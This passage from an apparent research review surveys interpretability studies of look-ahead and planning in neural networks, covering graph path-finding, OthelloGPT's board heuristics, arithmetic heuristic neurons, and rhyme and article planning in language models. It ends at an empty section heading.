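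Path merging has a stronger claim to being called search. The network works out which nodes can be reached from each child of the start and can then choose a child that leads to the goal. This amounts to generating alternatives, evaluating them and keeping one that works. The evaluation is only a yes or no, and the network never lists complete routes. It is still reasonable to call this a search, since a conventional search program also consists of simple operations. The label depends on whether the operations together respond correctly to distant changes, for example by choosing another child when someone removes an edge near the goal.

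A network can also find good paths with very little look-ahead. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, with 99.4% accuracy. They found no evidence that the network works through the path step by step. Its first layer gives each edge an activation, and the difference between two edges' activations reflects how far apart they are in the graph. The second layer attends to the edges at the current node and at the target, and the network picks a next node that appears close to the target. When Cohen and colleagues programmed this method directly, it was 99.3% accurate.

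This network resembles a game engine with a very good evaluator and a search depth of one. On most small graphs it gives the same answers as a full search, but it fails in different cases from path merging. Path merging fails when the goal is too many steps away for the number of layers. The networks that Cohen and colleagues trained had most trouble when several paths were almost equally short, where a small error in estimated distance can change the choice.

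## Othello and arithmetic: many narrow rules that add up to a skill

The networks in the previous sections use heuristics alongside some form of look-ahead. The tree network, for example, falls back on avoiding leaves when its climb doesn't reach far enough, and Leela's last layers bias it toward safe moves. A transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello seems to rely almost entirely on heuristics, and so do language models that do short sums. Both are accurate enough that one might expect them to use a proper algorithm.

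### Tracking an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

OthelloGPT has eight layers and 25 million parameters. It predicts the next move in an Othello game from the list of moves so far. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

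Knowing where the discs are helps in predicting legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises how earlier researchers found this information in the network's activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%. Other researchers then trained probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes were more than 99% accurate from the middle layers onwards, and editing the activations they read changed the network's predictions.

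A person would work out the board by replaying the game, but a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. jylin04 and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, conclude that it most likely combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. They describe one neuron's rule in full:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

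These four squares lie in a line that starts at the edge. The rule does not check D4, which is a centre square and so is occupied from the start. The discs become "theirs" because the player who has just moved is now the opponent. A neuron in the layer below checks B4 by blocking the rule unless B4 appears before A4 in the list of moves.

The rule is sometimes wrong. If the disc on B4 already belonged to the player who moved to A4, nothing in this line changes colour, including an opposing disc on C4. In such cases the network takes more layers to reach the correct board, but later rules usually outweigh the mistake. The rule also covers only this one line, so the network needs other neurons for similar lines elsewhere.

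A commenter on the post gives a reason why the network might not learn one general procedure. To work out which discs a move turns over, the network needs the board before that move, but each layer can read only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. If the network finishes each board at layer 5, the previous board is available only from layer 6, too late to compute the current board by layer 5. The network can apply rules that are probably right without waiting for the earlier boards to be finished. Another commenter suggests that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do, in which case using them isn't evidence that training failed.

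The network also uses narrow rules to get from the board to the legal moves. jylin04 and colleagues found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detect a group of disc patterns that make one particular move legal. Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

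jylin04 and colleagues then removed the neurons that detect one pattern and measured the effect on the move it makes legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without them. Some of the remaining computation may not consist of simple rules, and they do not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm.

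The A4 rule contains a small part of Othello's transition model, because it specifies how a move changes the board. But the network applies the rule to a move already played, to work out the current board, whereas look-ahead would apply such rules to possible future moves. Training on random games doesn't reward look-ahead, since the legality of the next move depends only on the current position.

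### How neurons combine to subtract

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do it. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", whose answers are single tokens, so each model had to compute the whole answer in one forward pass.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward neurons in the second half of the network then compute the answer at that position. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do most of this computation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple numerical patterns. Some respond when one of the numbers or the result lies in a certain range, and others respond to a remainder, to particular digits or to two equal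 numbers.

Many of these neurons raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. Their combined contribution to the score of an answer r is roughly

score(r) = Σ aₙ · vₙ(r),

where aₙ is how strongly neuron n responds to the prompt, vₙ(r) is how much its output favours r, and the sum runs over the neurons.

For 226 − 68, one of the real neurons responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Suppose that a second neuron responds to results ending in 8, and a third to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each adds one point to every answer that fits, some of the scores are:

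| Answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 68 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The only number up to 999 that fits all three rules is 158, though no single rule is enough to identify it. None of the neurons has to do the subtraction. The second could respond to certain pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 8.

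To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. Accuracy on sums that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on other sums. The model could still solve many of the affected sums because neurons for other heuristics also supported the right answer. The researchers then removed neurons for several heuristics that fit a particular sum. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

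The models' mistakes also fit this explanation. Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions correctly but only 84% of multiplications, whereas a correctly executed algorithm would get them all right. On average, more heuristics applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right, but the neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

These results come from models that read a number such as 226 as one token. Methods taught in school work on separate digits, so a model that reads digits one at a time might learn something closer to those methods.

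The same narrow rules can apply to a problem written in different forms. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared how three Llama 3 models handle arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found a core set of neurons that the models use for all three. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in words or code but failed it in symbols, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures.

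This is good evidence that the neurons can produce an answer in either format, but weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already largely present. The neurons' roles also varied between formats, and on average only 31% matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three.

### Testing heuristics against exact conversion

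A list of heuristics is more convincing if it predicts a model's behaviour better than an exact method does. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, made this comparison for seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, using questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units in metres. The first quantity is larger when the margin

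(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

A model could compare two quantities by converting them to a common unit, or by weighing two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues are enough when one quantity is far larger than the other, but they should cause errors when the quantities are close and the cues point in opposite directions. The models made such errors. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, and 75% to 79% when the ratio was below about 1.6.

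Sasaki and colleagues then fitted linear formulas to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer, using different information about the two quantities. For the smallest Qwen3 model and metric lengths, the formulas explained these shares of the variation:

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger, which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
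| Both quantities on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| The exact margin | 69% | 2% |

Finally, they looked for parts of the activations that correspond to the difference in numbers and the difference in units. They replaced these parts with activations from other comparisons and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did in 89% of cases, compared with 81% when they did the same for two quantities on a common scale. Guessing would score 50%.

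The intervention supports the claim that the model divides the problem into the two differences, but it cannot show that the model uses crude cues. The differences add up to the exact margin, so a model that computed both precisely and added them would always be right. The evidence for crude cues comes from the errors and the fitted formulas.

Sasaki and colleagues also warn that their methods do not rule out exact computation, and that a model may use both heuristics and exact computation. In their examples, a Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly, but when the gap between the quantities was very large, it sometimes just wrote that one was obviously bigger.

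### The heuristics hypothesis

If narrow rules can track a board and subtract, perhaps they can also plan. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (Sodium, 2024) proposes that all neural network computation may be best understood as a combination of heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from training data, such as a logical operation or a lookup. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because such a function could also be one step in working out consequences. On this view, networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

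Sodium does not deny that networks search or plan, but suggests treating these processes as built from heuristics. Sodium is unsure whether the Leela network learned general look-ahead or patterns that span several moves, but expects that researchers could break either down into heuristics.

This flexibility is also the proposal's main weakness. Sodium admits that an unlimited supply of heuristics can describe any computation, so some versions of the hypothesis cannot be disproved. Sodium relies instead on the claim that people will be able to understand the resulting description, which might contain between a thousand and a million heuristics for a single forward pass. Sodium also warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers should expect to find more of them even if both exist.

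In the discussion below the post, one critic points out that a computer is hard to understand even though the logic gates it is built from are easy to understand. Jeremy Gillen argues that the hypothesis needs stricter limits before anyone can draw predictions from it. One such limit might be that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others in the layers below. Sodium agrees that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but prefers to wait for more experiments.

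Another critic, Noosphere89, thinks language models contain both heuristics and fairly clean algorithms. The evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. It did well on shifts of 13, the most common kind online, which suggests memorised rules. But it did better on short shifts than on long ones, as it would if it counted through the alphabet one letter at a time and sometimes made a mistake.

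Sodium answers that a heuristic for moving one letter forward, which the model can repeat only a limited number of times, would produce the same results. Sodium also accepts that a set of such heuristics might count as an algorithm. The two therefore hardly disagree about what the model does, but they describe it at different levels. Small rules can still form an algorithm at a higher level. The Sokoban network's local filters, for example, together build whole routes.

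### Telling these cases apart from look-ahead

We can therefore infer little about whether a network looks ahead from whether it consists of small rules. A better test is whether any of its activations represent a future state or action, and whether changing those activations changes its current choice.

The patching and editing experiments showed that Leela and the Sokoban network pass this test. Passing it does not show how a network found the future move, so the dispute over patterns in Leela continues.

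Researchers have found nothing in OthelloGPT that qualifies as look-ahead. Its board representation affects its predictions but describes only the current position. The neurons that detect legal moves represent which moves are available now, not the positions that would follow.

The arithmetic neurons are a less obvious case because many of them encode a result that the model has not yet written. But that result is the token the model is currently choosing, so encoding it is not looking ahead. If the model instead wrote its answer one digit at a time, it would have to begin the answer to 226 + 78 with the 3 of 304, which is correct only because the tens column carries a 1. The model would be looking ahead if it represented the later digits in order to choose the 3.

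## Language models that choose a word before they reach it

A language model writing a rhyming couplet faces a problem much like writing 304 one digit at a time. The second line has to rhyme and make sense, but the model outputs only one token at a time. It could write the line without regard to the rhyme and try to produce a rhyming word at the end, when there may be none that fits. Or it could choose the rhyming word early and write a line that leads to it.

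### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses a word before reaching it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line without choosing the rhyme in advance.

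To trace the computation, they trained replacement layers that split it into features, the method Lin and colleagues later used on Leela. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" were active. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line. They also contributed to the word "like" by activating features that usually come before a comparison.

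When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead and no longer made a comparison. In another test, they suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but not at any other token they tried.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model's normal second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", but the earlier words in each line lead up to the injected word.

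The 70% figure measures how often the last word changed, not how well the rest of the line led up to it. Also, injecting a feature for a planned word shows that the model can use it, while the suppression test shows that the model was already using one. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. The evidence supports planning in some couplets by one model, which is a narrower claim than the statement in Anthropic's summary for general readers that Claude plans what it will say many words ahead.

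### Why reading a future word is not enough

Other researchers had looked for plans by training probes to predict a model's later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe doesn't show planning. For example, a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on only has to add two each time, yet a probe could predict many of the future numbers from its activations.

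They therefore require a representation of a future word or concept to meet two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word later.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write a context that fits the word.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition is needed. A representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation probably has no effect on that word.

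Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had interpreted as planning. Language models read the first sentence of a children's story and wrote a second that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. For every model, that second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually remained.

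The models could still read the rest of the prompt, so the choice of animal may depend on information at several tokens. There was also little to plan. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", and many other animals can be small and curious.

### Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming

A simpler test uses the English indefinite article. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an accountant", so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on descriptions of professions and objects.

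All the models chose the more common article, "a", more than 80% of the time when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models always chose "a", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were sometimes right, and the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

In a second task, some animals leave a group and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Now there is 1". Small models often got the number right but wrote the wrong verb before it, as in "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number by the time they had to write it, but did not use it to choose the verb one word earlier.

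In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They activated other features that favoured "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these planning features in two ways:

- In sentences that a model had completed correctly, they set the features to zero. This lowered the probability of the right article.
- In sentences that a model had got wrong, they raised the features to five times their normal activation. This greatly increased the probability of the right article, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

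Both effects appeared almost entirely in sentences that needed "an". This makes sense if the models write "a" by default and need the planned word only to write "an". The two middle-sized models seem to have the same mechanism as the largest but use it less reliably. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active.

The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To check, the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. This had a much weaker effect and hurt as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1", where the models used similar features.

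The ability does not extend to every similar task. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. They had few planning features for this task, and changing those features made little difference. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each common task rather than learning a general mechanism.

### Little preparation for a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

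The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near its end, features for "almost the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings information about the rhyme's sound into the second line, where it raises the scores of words that fit. The process is close to improvisation, although the information about the rhyme is available from the start.

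The researchers tested for planning by weakening the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but the changed line may not fit the new rhyme any better than the original line did.

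The researchers tested whether the line written under steering had been built to fit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from that line and from the original line, then had the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either line. When they gave it the steered line but stopped steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The tests therefore gave little evidence that the models had written the line to suit the new rhyme.

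In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary story text sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". But at best, about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had preceding words adapted to it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They looked for a feature that promotes a future word. Suppressing the feature had to change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the future word, and make the future word disappear. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met all these criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

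The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It began by writing the name of the list, "digits", to sort it. A feature for "sort" was already active before the model wrote that word. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max" instead, never sorted the list, and wrote a program that failed its tests. In other tasks, the model improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising within one program.

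### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether other models store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

They began with probes that predict the rhyming word. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first token of the second line, so information about the rhyme is concentrated at the line break and does not simply build up as the model writes. The difference between the two probes generally grew with model size.

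They then used activation patching to find out whether the models use this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in either "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear". They ran the "fright" prompt with activations from the "fear" prompt at one token, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer at that token:

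| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word of the first line stopped mattering at around layer 30, just as the line break began to matter. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. In the other models, a probe could find the rhyme at the line break, but those models took it from the last word of the first line.

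Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the model with the first line ending in the other word, recorded what these heads passed to the line break, and inserted only those outputs into the normal run. The rhyme switched 57% of the time, nearly as often as when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer. Inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

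*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's test on smaller open models, with similar replacement layers. Changes at the line break did not affect the rhyme in any of 8,640 generated lines. A word injected just before another token almost always affected that token, but had no effect six words later. The models apparently chose the rhyme when they reached it. The paper describes Anthropic's finding as "not recovered" rather than refuted, partly because it estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models it tested.

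### Why another study finds planning in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They report implicit planning, which takes place in a model's activations rather than its written output, in all 23 models they tested. The smallest has only 1 billion parameters.

The researchers steered each model from one rhyme to another. For example, they took the average activations for lines ending in words like "pain", subtracted the average for lines ending in words like "sick", and added the difference to the activations at one token of a new prompt. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

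Much of the conflict with Ma and Rui comes from where in the text each study intervened. Maar and colleagues steered at whichever token worked best, usually the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same effect in Gemma3 27B and did not test Gemma2 9B. Their results for the largest model in each family did not change when they used steering instead of patching.

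The studies differ more over whether a rhyme stored at the last word is a plan. Maar and colleagues count any earlier representation of a property of the later word as forward planning, so a rhyme's sound qualifies. But the model also gets the sound it has to match from the last word. Steering the model there is much like changing "brick" to "rain" in the prompt, which would also change the rhymes of a model that improvises them. The result shows where the model gets the rhyme, but it is weak evidence that the model has chosen a future word.

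A different test by Maar and colleagues provides better evidence. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a house of reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to complete the remaining text. If the model had prepared for the rhyme, that text should still make a word with the same rhyme more likely. Every model tested produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

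The subject of a couplet could partly explain this, since a line about the moon may well end in "night" whatever the rhyme. But the researchers also tested lines written under steering. The steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one, even though the first lines of their couplets ended in a different sound.

Hanna and Ameisen found almost no such effect in Qwen-3, a family that Maar and colleagues also tested. The results may differ because the two teams measured the effect differently. Maar and colleagues removed every other cue to the rhyme and compared the result with chance, so they could detect even slight preparation. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have hidden small differences between the lines. They also selected the rhyme features for steering with a rule that, they say, misses many such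 features.

These models may often prepare the last few words of a line but seldom the whole line, which would reconcile the results. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only towards the end of the second line.

The results for "a" and "an" also differ less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different answer to a question, such as "heart" instead of "eye", and the article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. They measured this shift, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured how often a model chose the right article. Maar and colleagues also used questions that small models could answer, and put two examples before each question, one with "a" and one with "an". A small model could pass this test and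 still choose "a" too often in Hanna and Ameisen's test.

One of their smaller experiments gives particularly clear evidence of a planned answer. The researchers gave Gemma3 27B a prompt in which there were seven keys and four were lost, and had it complete "Now there". Steering it towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. The effect was unusually large for this prompt, and steering rarely changed the number in others.

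### The effects of size and training

Larger models generally plan more in these studies, but size alone is not enough. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in the couplet experiments, doesn't use the rhyme at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, much as Huang and colleagues found with paths through graphs. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more. None of the couplet studies tested this directly, though Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions.

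These results are useful mainly as evidence of which mechanisms are possible and how to test for them. They don't establish a limit on what language models can plan, because all the models tested are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

### One candidate or several

Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and suppressing one led it to write a line that suited the other. It therefore represented two possible endings at once, as Leela can represent two lines of play. But the experiments do not show that it worked out a line for each word and kept the better one. The sound of "grab it" activates both words, and "carrot" in the first line may be enough to favour "rabbit".

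The smaller models have even less to compare. For "an accountant", the description brings up one noun, which affects the choice between "a" and "an". In couplets, the models mostly store the rhyming sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma2 9B between "night" and "light", which rhyme, the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points. In Gemma3 27B it changed by up to 50 points, still less than when they steered between different rhymes.

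The best cases count as look-ahead because a representation of a later word helps to choose an earlier one. Calling them search would require evidence that the model evaluates candidate words by the lines it would have to write to reach them. Researchers could test this by making one candidate harder to reach, for example by asking for a second line of only three words, but none of these studies did. If the model were comparing possible lines, its preference at the line break should shift towards the word that is easier to reach in three words.

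## How far ahead a language model's hidden states reach

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", features for "rabbit" were active seven words before the word itself. Researchers have tried to measure such distances in ordinary prose, written reasoning and programming. Their answers range from about two tokens to 25 steps of a programming task, partly because a model's horizon can mean three different things:

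- Decoding distance is how far ahead a probe can predict the model's text from its hidden states. (In a transformer, a hidden state is the list of activations at one token after one layer.)
- Causal distance is how far ahead the text changes when researchers alter a hidden state.
- Solving distance is how many steps of a problem the model has worked out before it writes any of them.

These distances can differ. For example, a model counting in twos has a long decoding distance but a short solving distance. A hidden state that marks a text as French may affect every later sentence without the model solving anything in advance. Most of the studies below measure decoding distance, which requires only a probe.

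### Tokens beyond the next one

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Future Lens*. They took the hidden state at the last token of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the language model GPT-J continues with "New York City". They inserted this state into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether GPT-J produced the same tokens.

Ordinary prompts recovered little information about later tokens from the hidden states, so the researchers trained ten artificial prompt tokens to extract more. With these, GPT-J correctly predicted the token after the next one up to 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often pairs of tokens occur together. Hidden states in the middle layers worked best for predicting later tokens, while those in the last layer worked best for the next token.

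The tests looked at most four tokens ahead and used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The model also received the correct tokens in between, so it could already read "New" when it had to produce "York". The transplant shows that one hidden state can make the model produce a later token in a new context. But GPT-J may not depend on that state in the original context, where it can read the whole prompt, as the models in Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment could.

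### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for such results. In pre-caching, a model computes something for use at later tokens that it doesn't need for the current one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones.

To separate the two, they changed how training assigns credit. In ordinary training, the error at token j adjusts the computation at that token and at every earlier one. If ℓⱼ is the error at token j, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ is its gradient with respect to the weights as used at token i, the total gradient is

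Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇ᵢℓⱼ.

The terms where j is greater than i reward pre-caching, which is preparation for later tokens. Myopic training drops these terms. If a myopic model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, then the ordinary model's performance requires little pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires a model to compute values before it needs them. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, the model has to output x. When it is on, the model has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives.

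The ordinary model learned to store sines for later use even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines were therefore never useful. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model.

The result was different for ordinary language. A small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not read anything from earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

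These errors are averages over all tokens, so they could hide preparation that matters at only a few, such as the choice between "a" and "an".

### Horizons that depend on the task

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. For each layer they trained an adapter, a small network that takes one hidden state and predicts the next eight tokens, the final answer or the length of the reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks. They had trained the smaller model on those tasks and expected it to show the longer planning horizon.

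A prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the adapter's top five predictions. Even by this lenient measure, and even for the specially trained model, accuracy was generally above 50% only for the next two tokens. It stayed high further ahead on two tasks, Parity (determining whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times) and Cycle (determining whether a path connects two points). The written reasoning in these tasks repeats a fixed pattern, so an adapter can predict much of it even if the model has solved nothing in advance.

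Parity also gives a clear measure of solving distance, because the model counts through the digits one at a time. The answer was not readable even one digit before the count ended. With one digit left, the adapter gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.97 just after the last digit.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the adapter could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute them to a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out plan.

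Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a method that does not require a probe for each target. They compressed all the hidden states for a prompt into a single code, A, from a limited set. They did the same for the last-layer state at a later token, which gave a code B. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information,

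I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

This value is zero if the prompt's code contains no information about the later code. Its size depends on the choice of codes, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. But in transformers trained to find paths through graphs, when a path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than the first. This would make sense if the network worked backwards from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network does. On longer paths, information about later nodes also remained high.

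Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. When a normally trained model wrote one correct path, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths the ratio was only 1.45. The model therefore keeps some information about a solution it does not use. This does not show that the model compared the two solutions, because a network that marked every node between the start and the goal would give the same result.

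### The subject of the next paragraph

A model could fix the topic of its next paragraph without fixing the wording. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Llama-3.2-3B by applying two decoders to hidden states from the break before a paragraph. One inserted the states into an empty prompt and let the model continue. The other mapped them linearly to a vector that a separate model could turn into text.

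On a measure of similarity in meaning, the two decoders scored 0.43 and 0.55. Llama scored 0.50 when it saw only the first five tokens of the real paragraph, and 0.82 when it saw all the preceding text. The linear map produced text on the right general subject for 76% of paragraphs, but only 3% of its texts matched on moderately specific details. Outlines of a whole response, decoded before the model began writing, were even weaker on detail.

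Some of this success doesn't require planning. Paragraphs in one answer usually share a subject, so a hidden state that recorded only the subject of the question would also score well. A second experiment reduced this problem by having Gemma-2-9B write about two unrelated topics in turn, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. The decoded text's similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it, so the hidden states apparently carry little information about a new topic until the model reaches the break.

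### Twenty-five steps of programming

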